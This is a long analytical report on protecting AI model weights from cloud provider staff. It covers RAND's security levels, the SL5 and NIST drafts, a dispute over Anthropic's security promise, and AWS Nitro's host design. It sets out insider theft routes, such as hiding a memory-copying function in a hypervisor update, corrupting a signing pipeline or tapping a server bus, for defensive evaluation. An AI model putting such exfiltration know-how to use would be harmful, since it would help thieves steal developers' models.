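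SL4's technical measures would also block most remote administration. All connections between the setup and the outside world must go through specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary code and supports only simple requests to use or train the model. Opening a remote shell isn't such a request, so SL4 excludes remote login from outside the setup, although RAND doesn't mention it. If the setup is a whole data center, however, an administrator inside the building could log in without crossing the setup's boundary, and only the rule on third parties would prevent it.

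Hardware must also limit how much data leaves the setup. RAND suggests a yearly limit, across all connections, of 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the setup could produce about 400 tokens a second across all its users, which would be very restrictive for a popular service. The limit would also apply to the provider's management network, so an operator couldn't move a running machine's memory to a host outside the setup. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

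Physical repairs would be slower as well. One or two people must not be able to reach the setup without further approval, so a technician accompanied by a colleague would still need that approval to replace a failed accelerator. Nobody may bring in a laptop, phone or USB stick. Everyone who enters must appear in both a written and a digital log.

RAND adds confidential computing at SL4 and sets conditions for it, including protection against physical attacks. Confidential computing is the only measure in SL1 through SL4 that directly addresses what the administrator of a running machine can read.

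### SL5: no one can take the weights out

SL5 allows two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects developers to use for training and at least some research. Several people must review anything that leaves the network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month.

The other is a purpose-built device modelled on a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys without revealing them. The device would hold the weights and run or fine-tune the model, but would have no function for outputting the weights. Its hardware would enforce these limits, so an engineer couldn't remove them by signing new software. RAND expects all models in production to run on such devices at SL5, though in 2024 it knew of no implementation.

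With devices of this kind, it matters much less whether a cloud provider is a third party. RAND says no individual or group could access the weights except through a few predetermined interactions, which would limit the developer's own engineers as well as the provider's. Provider staff could still try to break into the device or tamper with the equipment around it, so SL5 keeps strict rules for people too.

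Nobody, including authorized staff, may interact with the system alone. Armed guards protect the area, and inspectors frequently check equipment on the isolated network for drilled holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. There must be no alternative way to recover a lost key, even if the data are lost forever. RAND also forbids breaking security rules to restore a failed service. These last two measures rule out the emergency access that Google and Microsoft keep in their general-purpose clouds.

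SL5 is also the only level with measures to make people harder to threaten or extort, such as bodyguards and support from counterintelligence specialists for senior officials and individuals with access to sensitive materials. A developer that relied on provider employees for sensitive work would have to extend this protection to them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the level into a standard.

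### Why a host design has no level of its own

A host design can meet individual measures, but it can't reach a security level by itself, because most of the measures in Appendix B concern the developer. At SL3, for example, the developer needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of its staff, whichever is larger. At SL4 it needs a team of about 100 and must vet its investors. The developer also needs good passwords, prompt software updates and training against phishing, because removing operator access doesn't stop a thief with stolen credentials.

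A serious failure on the host can still keep an otherwise strong system below a level. A host design's score is therefore roughly the highest level a developer could reach on that host if it did everything else well. This limit isn't rigid, because RAND distinguishes between falling short of a benchmark and "achieving similar goals in a slightly different way". A design that fails an item may have another protection that serves the same purpose.

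The provider-access items are measures that affect what provider staff can access. Some come directly from Appendix B. Others extend a rule for the developer's employees to provider staff, because suppliers must be as secure as the developer. Brackets show the level at which each item first applies.

1. Guards and locks keep unauthorized people away from the servers (SL1). From SL3, every route from a public space has at least two barriers.
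2. The developer's security team has reviewed the provider, whose standards meet the developer's requirements (SL2).
3. The weights are on a network dedicated to sensitive data (SL3).
4. The machines that hold weights or keys serve no other organization and run no less secure work (SL3).
5. No third-party service has access to the weights (SL3). If the provider is a third party, its staff must have no means of reading them.
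6. Nobody can read the weights directly, and every permitted interface makes copying difficult (SL3).
7. At most 100 people can run arbitrary code with limited output, 50 can have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies, including provider staff (SL3).
8. Nobody has persistent access (SL3).
9. At least two people must approve every change to code that can reach the weights, including host software and firmware, and nobody can bypass the rule (SL3).
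10. The developer has validated that the provider's security is commensurate with its own (SL3).
11. The developer's hardware has at least a separate room, and third parties never have access to the weights or the protected setup (SL4).
12. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs (SL4).
13. Hardware limits how much data can leave the setup, and outside connections carry only simple requests to the model (SL4).
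14. The weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside purpose-built devices that can't output them (SL5).
15. Nobody works on the system alone, and there is no emergency route to the keys (SL5).

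## What later standards and developers' promises say about providers

RAND's 2024 benchmarks leave it unclear whether a developer at SL3 must keep its provider's staff from reading the weights, and no finished standard has since clarified this. In July 2026 Guo and Tomlinson still found no established standards or best practices specifically for AI data centers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, recommends developing a standard in phases, beginning with current best practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting a proven general baseline until an AI-specific standard exists.

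The most detailed draft, for SL5, adapts such a baseline. Developers have also made their own promises about weight security. In late 2025, the central question in a dispute over one of Anthropic's promises was whether a cloud provider's employees count as insiders.

### Who may enter the room under the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that aims to enable frontier developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, which means it adds guidance to those controls without replacing them. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and a vetted workforce.

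Data center operators helped shape the draft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, they take part in the taskforce alongside developers, chip makers and government representatives. The acknowledgments name the security chief of Fluidstack, a GPU cloud, and a former security chief of Google Cloud. They also name OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues warn that being named doesn't imply endorsement, and it doesn't commit any company to adopting the standard.

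The design puts machines with direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves", inside a network with no outside connections. All the network's hardware sits in "Red Zones", rooms built to US government rules for handling sensitive intelligence. Only people with the draft's highest clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including a vendor, must stay with an escort who holds that clearance, and a log must record everything they do.

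A provider's technicians could therefore work at SL5 either by getting the highest clearance or by accepting an escort. The escort rule is looser than RAND's benchmark, which bars third parties from the protected setup at SL4 and above. It is also more practical, because AI hardware fails often. But an escort can't see whether a replacement part contains altered firmware, so the rule protects the weights only if someone also checks the part. On a strict reading, each repair by an outside technician also occupies two cleared people.

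### Clearances without a government

Thiergart and colleagues give every position one of five "sensitivity levels", depending on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The lowest covers ordinary corporate access and the highest covers custodians of the weights. They also assign levels to people at outside firms who develop critical hardware.

Everyone fills in a background disclosure modelled on the form for US security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and references. Obligations grow with access. People at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, people at the fourth must give notice of travel, and people at the fifth must accept restrictions on later employment.

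Under the draft, staff at the highest level are rescreened every 13 months. This is less demanding than RAND's extensive screening every six months at SL3, two levels lower. The draft relies more on monitoring between screenings, which ranges from periodic criminal record checks at the lowest level to intensive monitoring of a custodian's work on protected systems at the highest.

These measures are aimed at the people a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can carry them out well enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. They don't settle how to screen foreign citizens and staff at international offices to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring.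 A provider with on-call engineers in a dozen countries would face these problems on a much larger scale.

### What root access would be worth at SL5

Several of the draft's technical controls would make a provider's root login much less useful. The draft allows software to run in a weight enclave only after it has been tested and signed, and it forbids interactive coding environments there. An ordinary root shell, which lets an administrator run commands at will, would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest clearance.

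Thiergart and colleagues also require the accelerator to block the host from reading memory that holds sensitive data. The host must not be able to override this "even with privileged access", and the chip must reject firmware its manufacturer hasn't signed. This is where the draft most clearly addresses provider staff, because an administrator who controls the host would still be unable to read the weights. Commercial chips don't yet fully meet the requirement, so a developer can't comply just by changing a provider's contract.

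The draft requires hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves an enclave, as a last barrier meant to hold even if an insider defeats the other controls unnoticed. RAND gives a figure for this cap, while the draft has each organization set its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

The draft's largest gap on provider staff is maintenance. The NIST catalog has a separate family of controls for it, covering remote repairs and maintenance staff, but the draft adds guidance to ten other families and none to this one. A complete SL5 overlay is supposed to build on existing baselines for secret US government data, so a provider would presumably have to follow their maintenance rules. But those baselines weren't written for data centers where accelerators fail every day, and the draft doesn't yet specify how a technician should clear the weights from a server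 or how to verify the server afterwards.

The draft is more explicit about subcontractors. The main contractor must pass security requirements on to the firms below it, and the organization must look into suppliers four or five steps removed. If a GPU cloud leases space in another company's building and hires a third company for repairs, the requirements would apply to all three companies.

A provider might also accredit its own facility. The draft lets an organization's chief security officer or site security manager do this, where the US intelligence community would use a government official. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. If the provider runs the site, the developer would have good reason to insist on doing its own inspection.

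### RAND's SL3 standard and its sealed data centers

A standard for SL3 would be the most useful document for developers today, because RAND's wording is hardest to interpret at that level. Jair Aguirre of RAND was due to present one at the July 2026 workshop, directly after Thiergart's talk on SL5. NIST's agenda gives only the title of his talk, so it doesn't show whether RAND now treats a cloud provider as a third party. Until developers can read the standard, any score has to be based on the 2024 benchmark, despite its ambiguity.

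For the highest security level, RAND's engineers try to reduce the number of people needed, while the SL5 draft puts much of its effort into vetting them. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) call for "minimal on-site presence" and see limited upside in adding controls to a general-purpose data center instead. The purpose-built facilities that RAND proposed in August 2026 would split the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction.

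The software in such a facility is fixed, so nobody needs standing permission to change it, and few people enter the building, which leaves an attacker fewer people to recruit. The setup is inflexible, so a developer that replaces its models every few months and moves them between thousands of rented servers couldn't run its main service this way. The design is still a proposal and imposes no duty on any existing cloud.

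### NIST's draft on AI data centers

NIST's draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson) is a threat analysis meant to inform later guidelines. It warns about insiders but sets no limit on what administrators may do. Public comment on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

They describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centers. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators need to protect the facility from malicious code that a tenant might run. The operator's need is a reason not to shut its staff out completely, because an operator who can't look inside a tenant's machine has fewer ways to notice an attack coming from it.

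Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing as a protection against data center operators as well as hackers. They also recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. The same principle would fit an administrator's request to open a shell on a host. None of this advice is binding, and a provider could follow all of it and still keep standing root access, because the draft doesn't tell providers to remove it.

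The draft covers remote access to servers by a provider's administrators, but not background checks, guards, buildings or the supply chain. NIST plans to cover those in a related project. Bribing a technician to attach a device to a server involves both areas, so the finished guidelines will need to work together to address it.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the company's own scale of safeguards, the AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3.

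Under the version of the policy in force in late 2025, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The stated reason was that further testing should confirm the model wouldn't add much to these attackers' ability to do harm.

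After an update on 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 promise also excluded "sophisticated" insiders and insiders working for a state. The policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to the systems that handle the weights, or could ask for temporary access. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including those with significant access, so a developer could keep the ASL-3 promise and still fall short of SL3.

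Anthropic's policy did not promise to protect against a state that recruits or coerces a provider's technician. It excluded targeted state operations and named "insider compromise" as an example, regardless of who employed the insider. The policy was much less clear about theft by the host company itself.

### The argument that the promise covers Anthropic's hosts

On the online forum LessWrong, Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver. Habryka, who runs the forum, published the post on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its Claude models. The argument has four premises:

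1. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at the companies that host its weights.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep Claude's weights in many ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

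Anthropic would then probably have been breaking its promise. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the May update had put the attack outside the policy's scope. The replies are compatible, since a company can apply one standard everywhere and still exclude some attackers from it.

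### Are a host's employees insiders?

The first premise depends on the meaning of "insider", which the policy didn't fully define. Habryka took it to mean people who work at Anthropic. Karnofsky read it more broadly, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He argued that people with authorized access form a natural group because they are hard to defend against wherever they work, and because the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

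Later in the exchange, Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. The policy's definition refers to access to the systems that process the weights, and he didn't know why. The difference matters because many of a host's employees may be able to access a server without being authorized to access the weights on it.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | A host's employee who can reach the machine but has no permission to use the weights | What happens to the first premise |
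|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people | Not excluded | It holds |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights | Not excluded | It holds for most of the host's staff |
| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights | Excluded | It fails |

The last reading clears Anthropic of the charge, but Habryka estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed and thought that most of those excluded would be Anthropic's own people. Neither gave an actual count, which only the hosts could supply.

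The policy's wording somewhat supports Habryka. It listed "internal employees" among the attackers and explained the two kinds of insider in a note to that phrase. It also required Anthropic to document how its models met the criteria in a partner's environment, which suggests that it treated hosts as places to secure rather than as part of the company. RAND's usage gives weaker support. One commenter who searched the 2024 report found a passage that gives company employees as an example of insiders, so the term could include others, but almost every other passage on insider threats mentions only employees.

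Anthropic has a better defense in its policy's use of the word "most", since a standard that protects against most attackers might still fail against three unusually well-placed ones. That reading is strained, because the policy lists corporate espionage teams without qualification, but it means the charge is not proved even if a host could take the weights.

### Could a host take the weights?

Habryka based the second premise on the many cloud regions where customers could use Claude. This is indirect evidence, because a request made in one region may go to a server in another. But Clinton's reply confirmed that Anthropic deploys in clouds, and nobody in the exchange denied that the hosts' data centers held the weights. None of this shows how well protected those servers were.

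A commenter objected to the third and fourth premises on technical grounds, arguing that physical access to a server room isn't access to the data and citing AWS's Nitro hosts, which have no staff login. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also pointed to an Anthropic paper on protecting models during use, which recommends measures that most data centers hadn't adopted.

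The objection is strong if the thief is a lone technician, but weak if it is the company itself. Nitro's restrictions, like the rule that two people must approve a code change, depend on the company wanting them to work. An executive with enough authority could order the people who build and sign the host software to change it, which they could do without opening a rack. Such an order would involve many employees, any of whom might refuse or report it, so the theft would be difficult to keep secret. Still, the design can't rule it out, because the same company builds the restrictions and employs the people who can change them. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the machines but didn't have permission to use the weights would find the weights quite difficult to extract, though he said he wasn't confident.

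Critics also doubted that a cloud provider would have a motive to steal a customer's model, since the theft would probably be a felony and its discovery could ruin the provider's cloud business. Habryka largely agreed, putting the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6 per cent. But he replied that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, with no exception for those unlikely to try. That is a fair point about the promise, though a developer should still take the 6 per cent estimate into account when deciding where to spend its security budget.

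One commenter argued that criminals often get in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that doesn't defend against people with access can hardly claim to be highly protected from cybercrime. The same applies to a cloud provider's administrators. Anthropic's policy covers a gang that steals an administrator's credentials, even if it doesn't cover the administrator. To keep its promise to protect against the gang, Anthropic would have to limit what the administrator's account could do, however the policy defines "insider".

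### What the 2026 rewrite changes

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so the post's charge applies to a version no longer in force. Only the first of the charge's four premises depends on the old wording. The others concern where the weights are and what a host could do with them. If Anthropic no longer promises to resist corporate espionage teams, it can't be breaking that promise, but its hosts have the same access as before.

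The dispute also suggests checking whether any developer's commitment, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, names the provider's staff, whether it excludes people by their employer or by their access, and whether it covers an outsider who has taken over a provider employee's account. A commitment that addresses none of these points gives the developer's customers no reason to think that the provider's administrators can't read the weights.

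## Hyperscaler hosts without administrator login

In the dispute over Anthropic's promise, one commenter pointed out that AWS employees can't log in to AWS's Nitro hosts. *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) explains how these hosts work. AWS has used this design for every virtual machine type it has launched since the start of 2018 on EC2, its server rental service.

A developer that ran its own machines on Nitro could probably reach SL3 if it also arranged a dedicated network, unshared servers and a hands-on inspection. It couldn't reach SL4 in an ordinary AWS data center, mostly for reasons unrelated to logins. Google and Microsoft also restrict their staff tightly, but both keep some means of staff access.

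### A server in two parts

On a conventional cloud server, the same processors run the customers' virtual machines and the provider's management software, and an administrator can usually log in to that software. AWS moved almost all of the management software onto separate circuit boards called Nitro Cards, each a small computer with its own processor and firmware. The cards sit in the same enclosure as the main board, which runs the customers' virtual machines, and exchange data with it over PCI Express, the standard internal connection for add-on hardware.

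Some cards handle the network and others handle storage, and both kinds encrypt data as it leaves the server and decrypt it as it enters. AWS says the keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, which neither its operators nor the customer's programs can reach.

One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the others. AWS's management systems can send the server commands only through this card. The controller stores the firmware for the whole machine on an encrypted drive. It checks its own software stage by stage as it starts up. If anything has changed, the rest of the drive stays locked and AWS takes the server out of service.

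The Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, extends these checks to the rest of the machine. At start-up it holds the main processors and the baseboard management controller in reset until the Nitro Controller has verified their firmware. While the server runs, the chip stops the main processors from rewriting firmware. Blocking these writes matters most when a customer rents a whole server with no hypervisor, because that customer could otherwise leave altered firmware for the next customer.

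The baseboard management controller has a private connection to the Nitro Cards, so an administrator can reach it only through commands that the Nitro Controller accepts. This keeps administrators from using the management controller to get around the host's lack of an administrator login.

The hypervisor is the only AWS software left on the main processors. It has no network connection, file system or shell. Liguori adds in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that it has no equivalent of a root user.

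During normal operation, none of these parts initiates communication. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for commands from the Nitro Controller, which waits for commands from AWS's management systems. The server sends even usage statistics only when those systems request them. AWS treats any attempt by the hypervisor to contact another component as a sign of a flaw or a break-in. An attacker who planted a memory-copying function in the hypervisor would therefore need a way to get the weights out that is harder to detect, such as hiding them in the customer's own network traffic.

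### Restarting a stuck server

To restart a server that has stopped responding, an administrator first obtains an access token. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of NCC Group's review, describes these tokens as tied to a person, limited to certain commands on certain machines, and short-lived. Quotas limit how many machines one person could disrupt by misusing a token.

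The restart command travels over an encrypted channel to the Nitro Controller, which checks whether the administrator is allowed to issue it. AWS logs the request even if the check fails. The controller then resets the main board through the Security Chip, verifies the firmware and supplies a clean copy of the hypervisor on a read-only drive. The administrator learns whether the restart worked. No command returns the contents of memory, and if the restart fails, the administrator can't log in to find out why.

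Redford and Kuan also say the design should prevent administrators from moving a customer's data or memory to another machine, installing a special software version on one customer's machine, or using an emergency procedure to lift the protections. The ban on moving memory rules out theft by snapshot. The reviewers describe the damage a malicious user could do as comparable to an ordinary hardware failure. That comparison is fair for a developer worried about theft but less reassuring for one worried about sabotage.

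### Accelerator servers

To be useful to an AI developer, Nitro must cover AI accelerators as well as ordinary servers. AWS's design paper says the hypervisor assigns GPUs and AWS's own accelerators to virtual machines, as well as memory and processors. Rama (2024) quotes AWS as saying the protection against operator access covers its Trainium and Inferentia chips and four families of GPU servers (P4, P5, G5 and G6). Rama also reports that AWS and Nvidia were working to combine Nitro with racks of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. In 2026 Wilson made the same claim about AI accelerators in general, and said that inference must not expose model weights to operators.

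All of this comes from AWS's own description. The hypervisor helps recover from hardware errors, and an error report that included a large piece of an accelerator's memory would contain weights. A developer should therefore ask what diagnostic data AWS collects when an accelerator fails.

The protection is also weaker when AWS runs the model as a managed service. The team running the service controls the software inside the virtual machine, as any other customer would, so banning host logins doesn't keep that team out. In its terms for Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers, AWS says it won't access a customer's customized model "except as necessary to maintain or provide" the service or to obey the law. A developer that supplies its own model to Bedrock may have negotiated stricter terms.

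### What NCC Group examined

AWS's design paper is detailed, but an outsider can't check it against a production server. NCC Group's review from early 2023 adds an independent opinion. Redford announced the public report that May.

The reviewers assessed seven claims about Nitro hosts:

1. AWS employees have no mechanism to log in.
2. No administrative command can access customer content on the host.
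3. Employees have no mechanism to read content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network volumes.
4. Employees have no mechanism to read encrypted network traffic.
5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorization.
6. AWS always logs administrative commands.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven. They relied mostly on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and on AWS documents. They read the internal documents on an AWS system and took no copies.

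The reviewers didn't run practical tests or examine the implementation in detail. Their scope excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, the general EC2 management services, and physical security. They also say they can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the machines match the design.

The finding about logins is the most convincing, because a login needs accounts, software to accept connections and procedures for using it, and reviewers with months of access to the designers would have had a good chance of noticing these. The finding about software is weaker. Redford and Kuan concluded that even a malicious Nitro developer couldn't slip an unauthorized function into the system, partly because of the incentives AWS gives its staff. A foreign intelligence service recruits people by changing their incentives, with money or threats, so this part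 of the reasoning doesn't apply to the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

The review also covers the system only as it was in early 2023, before AWS introduced its newest hypervisor component.

### A promise in the contract

AWS states in its service terms that its staff have no technical means to read, copy or extract a customer's content on a Nitro machine or on encrypted volumes attached to it. Customers can choose unencrypted volumes, as Redford and Kuan note, but AWS's assurance doesn't cover those.

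A contractual promise is better evidence than marketing because AWS could face legal claims if the promise were false. AWS therefore has a reason to keep the design as described, and customers have a reason to believe that its lawyers have checked the promise with its engineers. But the promise offers little remedy if weights are stolen, because the developer would have to show that the leak came through AWS, and compensation would not recover the stolen copy.

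### What the mathematical proof covers

The strongest evidence is for the narrowest claim, which concerns AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine. This small program, released in June 2026, separates virtual machines from one another and from the rest of the hypervisor. The release applies to servers with AWS's Graviton5 general-purpose processor (InfoQ, 2026).

When a virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor looks up the corresponding physical address in a set of tables. Whatever controls these tables determines which memory each program can reach. Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025) states that the engine controls these tables. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the rest of the hypervisor must go through the engine to access a virtual machine's memory, processor state or devices.

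AWS's engineers used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference on theorem proving. Software called Isabelle/HOL checked about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, up from about 260,000 in December 2025. The proofs establish three kinds of property:

- **Functional correctness.** Each verified operation does what its specification says, always finishes, and never causes a memory error or crash.
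- **Confidentiality.** If two states of the system look the same to an observer, they still look the same after a verified operation, even if a virtual machine's private data differ between them. The specification lists some information that may leave the machine as an exception.
- **Integrity.** An operation on one virtual machine doesn't change the private state of another.

The proofs cover the operations that create, run and shut down virtual machines, some utility functions, and part of the handling of memory faults. They don't yet cover managing PCI devices. Accelerators are normally PCI devices, so AWS has yet to verify the operation that assigns one to a developer's virtual machine. The proofs also assume that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into a program, work correctly.

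For a developer worried about provider staff, the engine mainly helps by leaving an insider less code to attack. A malicious change elsewhere in the hypervisor shouldn't let an insider read a virtual machine's memory. But AWS also writes and signs the engine, and a proof about source code doesn't show which program a server has loaded. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. This would help a developer more if each server could also prove that it was running the inspected version.

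### How Google and Microsoft differ

Google and Microsoft both offer controls that let customers approve staff access. These controls are useful, but they show that the companies keep some way to reach customer data, because otherwise customers would have nothing to approve. The table compares their published rules with AWS's.

| | AWS Nitro | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine staff access | No login to the host | A few infrastructure teams can get a shell with a colleague's approval | Engineers can request direct access to customer data |
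| Emergencies | No override, according to NCC Group | Offline keys for lockouts, which one person can use | Microsoft can act without the customer's approval |
| Customer's approval | Not needed for the host, because staff can't read its data | Optional, and customers can insist on signed approvals | Optional, through Customer Lockbox |
| Changes to production software | The author and at least two reviewers | At least one reviewer besides the author for most code, with an emergency override | Customer Lockbox doesn't govern such changes |

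In ordinary operation, Google restricts staff access to its hosts about as tightly as AWS does. In an emergency, however, a Google engineer can use a lockout key or run a program that nobody else has reviewed. Google accepts this risk to keep its services running. AWS avoids it, although some faults then take longer to diagnose.

Microsoft is harder to place because Customer Lockbox shows that its engineers can sometimes access customer data, but doesn't show that they can read the memory of every virtual machine. A developer renting from Microsoft would need to ask specifically about the hosts that run its accelerators.

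### The engineers who release the host's software

AWS's administrators can't put a memory-copying function on a Nitro host, but its engineers write the hypervisor and firmware and could try to include one. Customers therefore have to trust that the hypervisor "behaves correctly and not maliciously", as the security firm Trail of Bits writes in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024). Nitro Enclaves are isolated compartments inside a customer's virtual machine.

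AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes how AWS reviews, builds, and installs software changes. At least one other engineer or stakeholder reviews each change, as does an experienced EC2 engineer from a special review program. The change must then pass automated checks that nobody can skip. An automated pipeline builds the software and signs it with a key that is accessible only through the pipeline, which logs each use. A separate system installs the new version in waves across AWS's regions and reverses the installation if machines behave oddly.

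An insider could attack this process through collusion or deception. Collusion would take at least three people, the author and both reviewers. Deception might take only the author, if they could disguise a leak as an innocent programming error. Reviewers miss honest errors, so they could miss a deliberate one too. The gradual rollout might not help, because it is good at catching software that malfunctions, and a function that stayed dormant until it received a particular command might cause no malfunction.

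The remaining option is to corrupt the pipeline. Someone who could alter the build system might get it to sign software that differs from the reviewed code. AWS doesn't say in its description how many people administer the pipeline, or whether any of them could do this alone. A developer aiming for SL3 should ask AWS, because anyone who could do it alone would count towards RAND's limit of 20 people able to copy the weights.

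Nitro concentrates the risk in fewer people than a conventional cloud does. On a conventional cloud, one dishonest administrator with root can copy the weights from any server within reach, but must steal from each server separately. On Nitro, a thief needs several accomplices or a well-hidden flaw to compromise an update, but that update could expose every server that receives it. The developer would probably not notice, because AWS can replace a hypervisor while customers' machines keep running.

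### Keys and customer identities

Other AWS staff run the systems that decide who a customer is and which keys that customer may use. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* follows a customer's request to attach an encrypted storage volume to a running machine. AWS checks the customer's identity and permissions before it sends any commands to the host.

The volume has its own data key, which AWS's key service protects with a master key. AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* explains that the data key stays in the server's Nitro hardware until the customer detaches the volume. If a developer responds to a theft by disabling the master key, a machine that already has the volume attached can therefore keep reading it. The developer also has to detach the volume or stop the machine.

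An insider who could make AWS's systems accept a false identity might attach the developer's volume to another machine without touching the original host. AWS presumably guards against this, but NCC Group left the general EC2 management services out of its review. The developer can add its own protection by encrypting the weights a second time, with a key that its own server releases only to machines that prove they are running the right software. AWS has offered this kind of proof, called attestation, for ordinary EC2 machines since 2025, according to Wilson. Attestation identifies the software in the customer's machine, so it is more useful against an impostor's machine than against a malicious hypervisor.

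### Technicians at the racks

Technicians still have to repair the hardware. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says the company strictly controls entry at the perimeter of its data centers and again at the buildings. NCC Group didn't assess those controls or Nitro's resistance to physical attack.

The storage card decrypts data before passing it to the main board, so the weights may cross that connection in readable form while the model loads, and a device attached there could record them. A second layer of encryption would protect the weights on this connection, but they would still be readable in main memory and on the way to the accelerators unless the hardware encrypted them there too.

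Such an attack is much harder than logging in. The technician would have to fit the device to the right server without breaking it, then carry terabytes of recorded data out of the building or send it over a network. Nitro's start-up checks can detect altered firmware, but a device that only recorded data wouldn't alter any.

### Nitro's score against the provider-access items

The table shows how the fifteen provider-access items apply to a developer that runs its own machines on Nitro in a standard AWS region, assuming AWS's description of the design is accurate.

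| Item | Result | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guards and two barriers (SL1, SL3) | Probably passes | AWS's building security |
| 2. Provider reviewed (SL2) | Can pass | The developer's own review |
| 3. Dedicated network (SL3) | Fails | A dedicated region, such as GovCloud, would fix it |
| 4. Unshared machines (SL3) | Fails by default | Renting whole servers and using separate hardware for keys |
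| 5. No third-party access (SL3) | Passes | No login |
| 6. No direct reading of weights (SL3) | Passes for AWS staff | No login; the developer must restrict its own staff |
| 7. Caps on people (SL3) | Passes for administrators | No login, and how many people control the release pipeline |
| 8. No persistent access (SL3) | Passes for AWS staff | No login |
| 9. Two people approve every change (SL3) | Probably passes | AWS's release process |
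| 10. Provider's security validated (SL3) | Undecided | A hands-on test by or for the developer |
| 11. Separate room, no third parties (SL4) | Fails | A room that only the developer's own vetted staff enter |
| 12. Confidential computing (SL4) | Disputed | Whether the term covers a host whose owner can replace the hypervisor |
| 13. Hardware limit on output (SL4) | Fails | Additional hardware |
| 14. Isolated network or sealed device (SL5) | Fails | A different kind of facility or machine |
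| 15. No lone work, no emergency route to keys (SL5) | Fails | Staffing rules and a key system without recovery |

Removing the login settles items 5, 6 and 8 and most of item 7 for AWS's administrators, and these are the items on which RAND's wording is most ambiguous. Because administrators have no way to read the weights, it no longer matters for them whether a cloud provider counts as a third party, and Nitro passes on all three readings of SL3. AWS's release engineers still have an indirect route to the weights, which a stricter reader might object to, but so does any supplier of hardware or system software. At SL3, RAND addresses this route by requiring several people to approve changes, and it does not forbid outside code.

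The developer has to obtain items 3, 4 and 10 separately. GovCloud satisfies RAND's requirement for a dedicated network, but it may not suit a developer with customers around the world. Unshared servers are easier to arrange, because Nitro lets a customer rent a whole machine.

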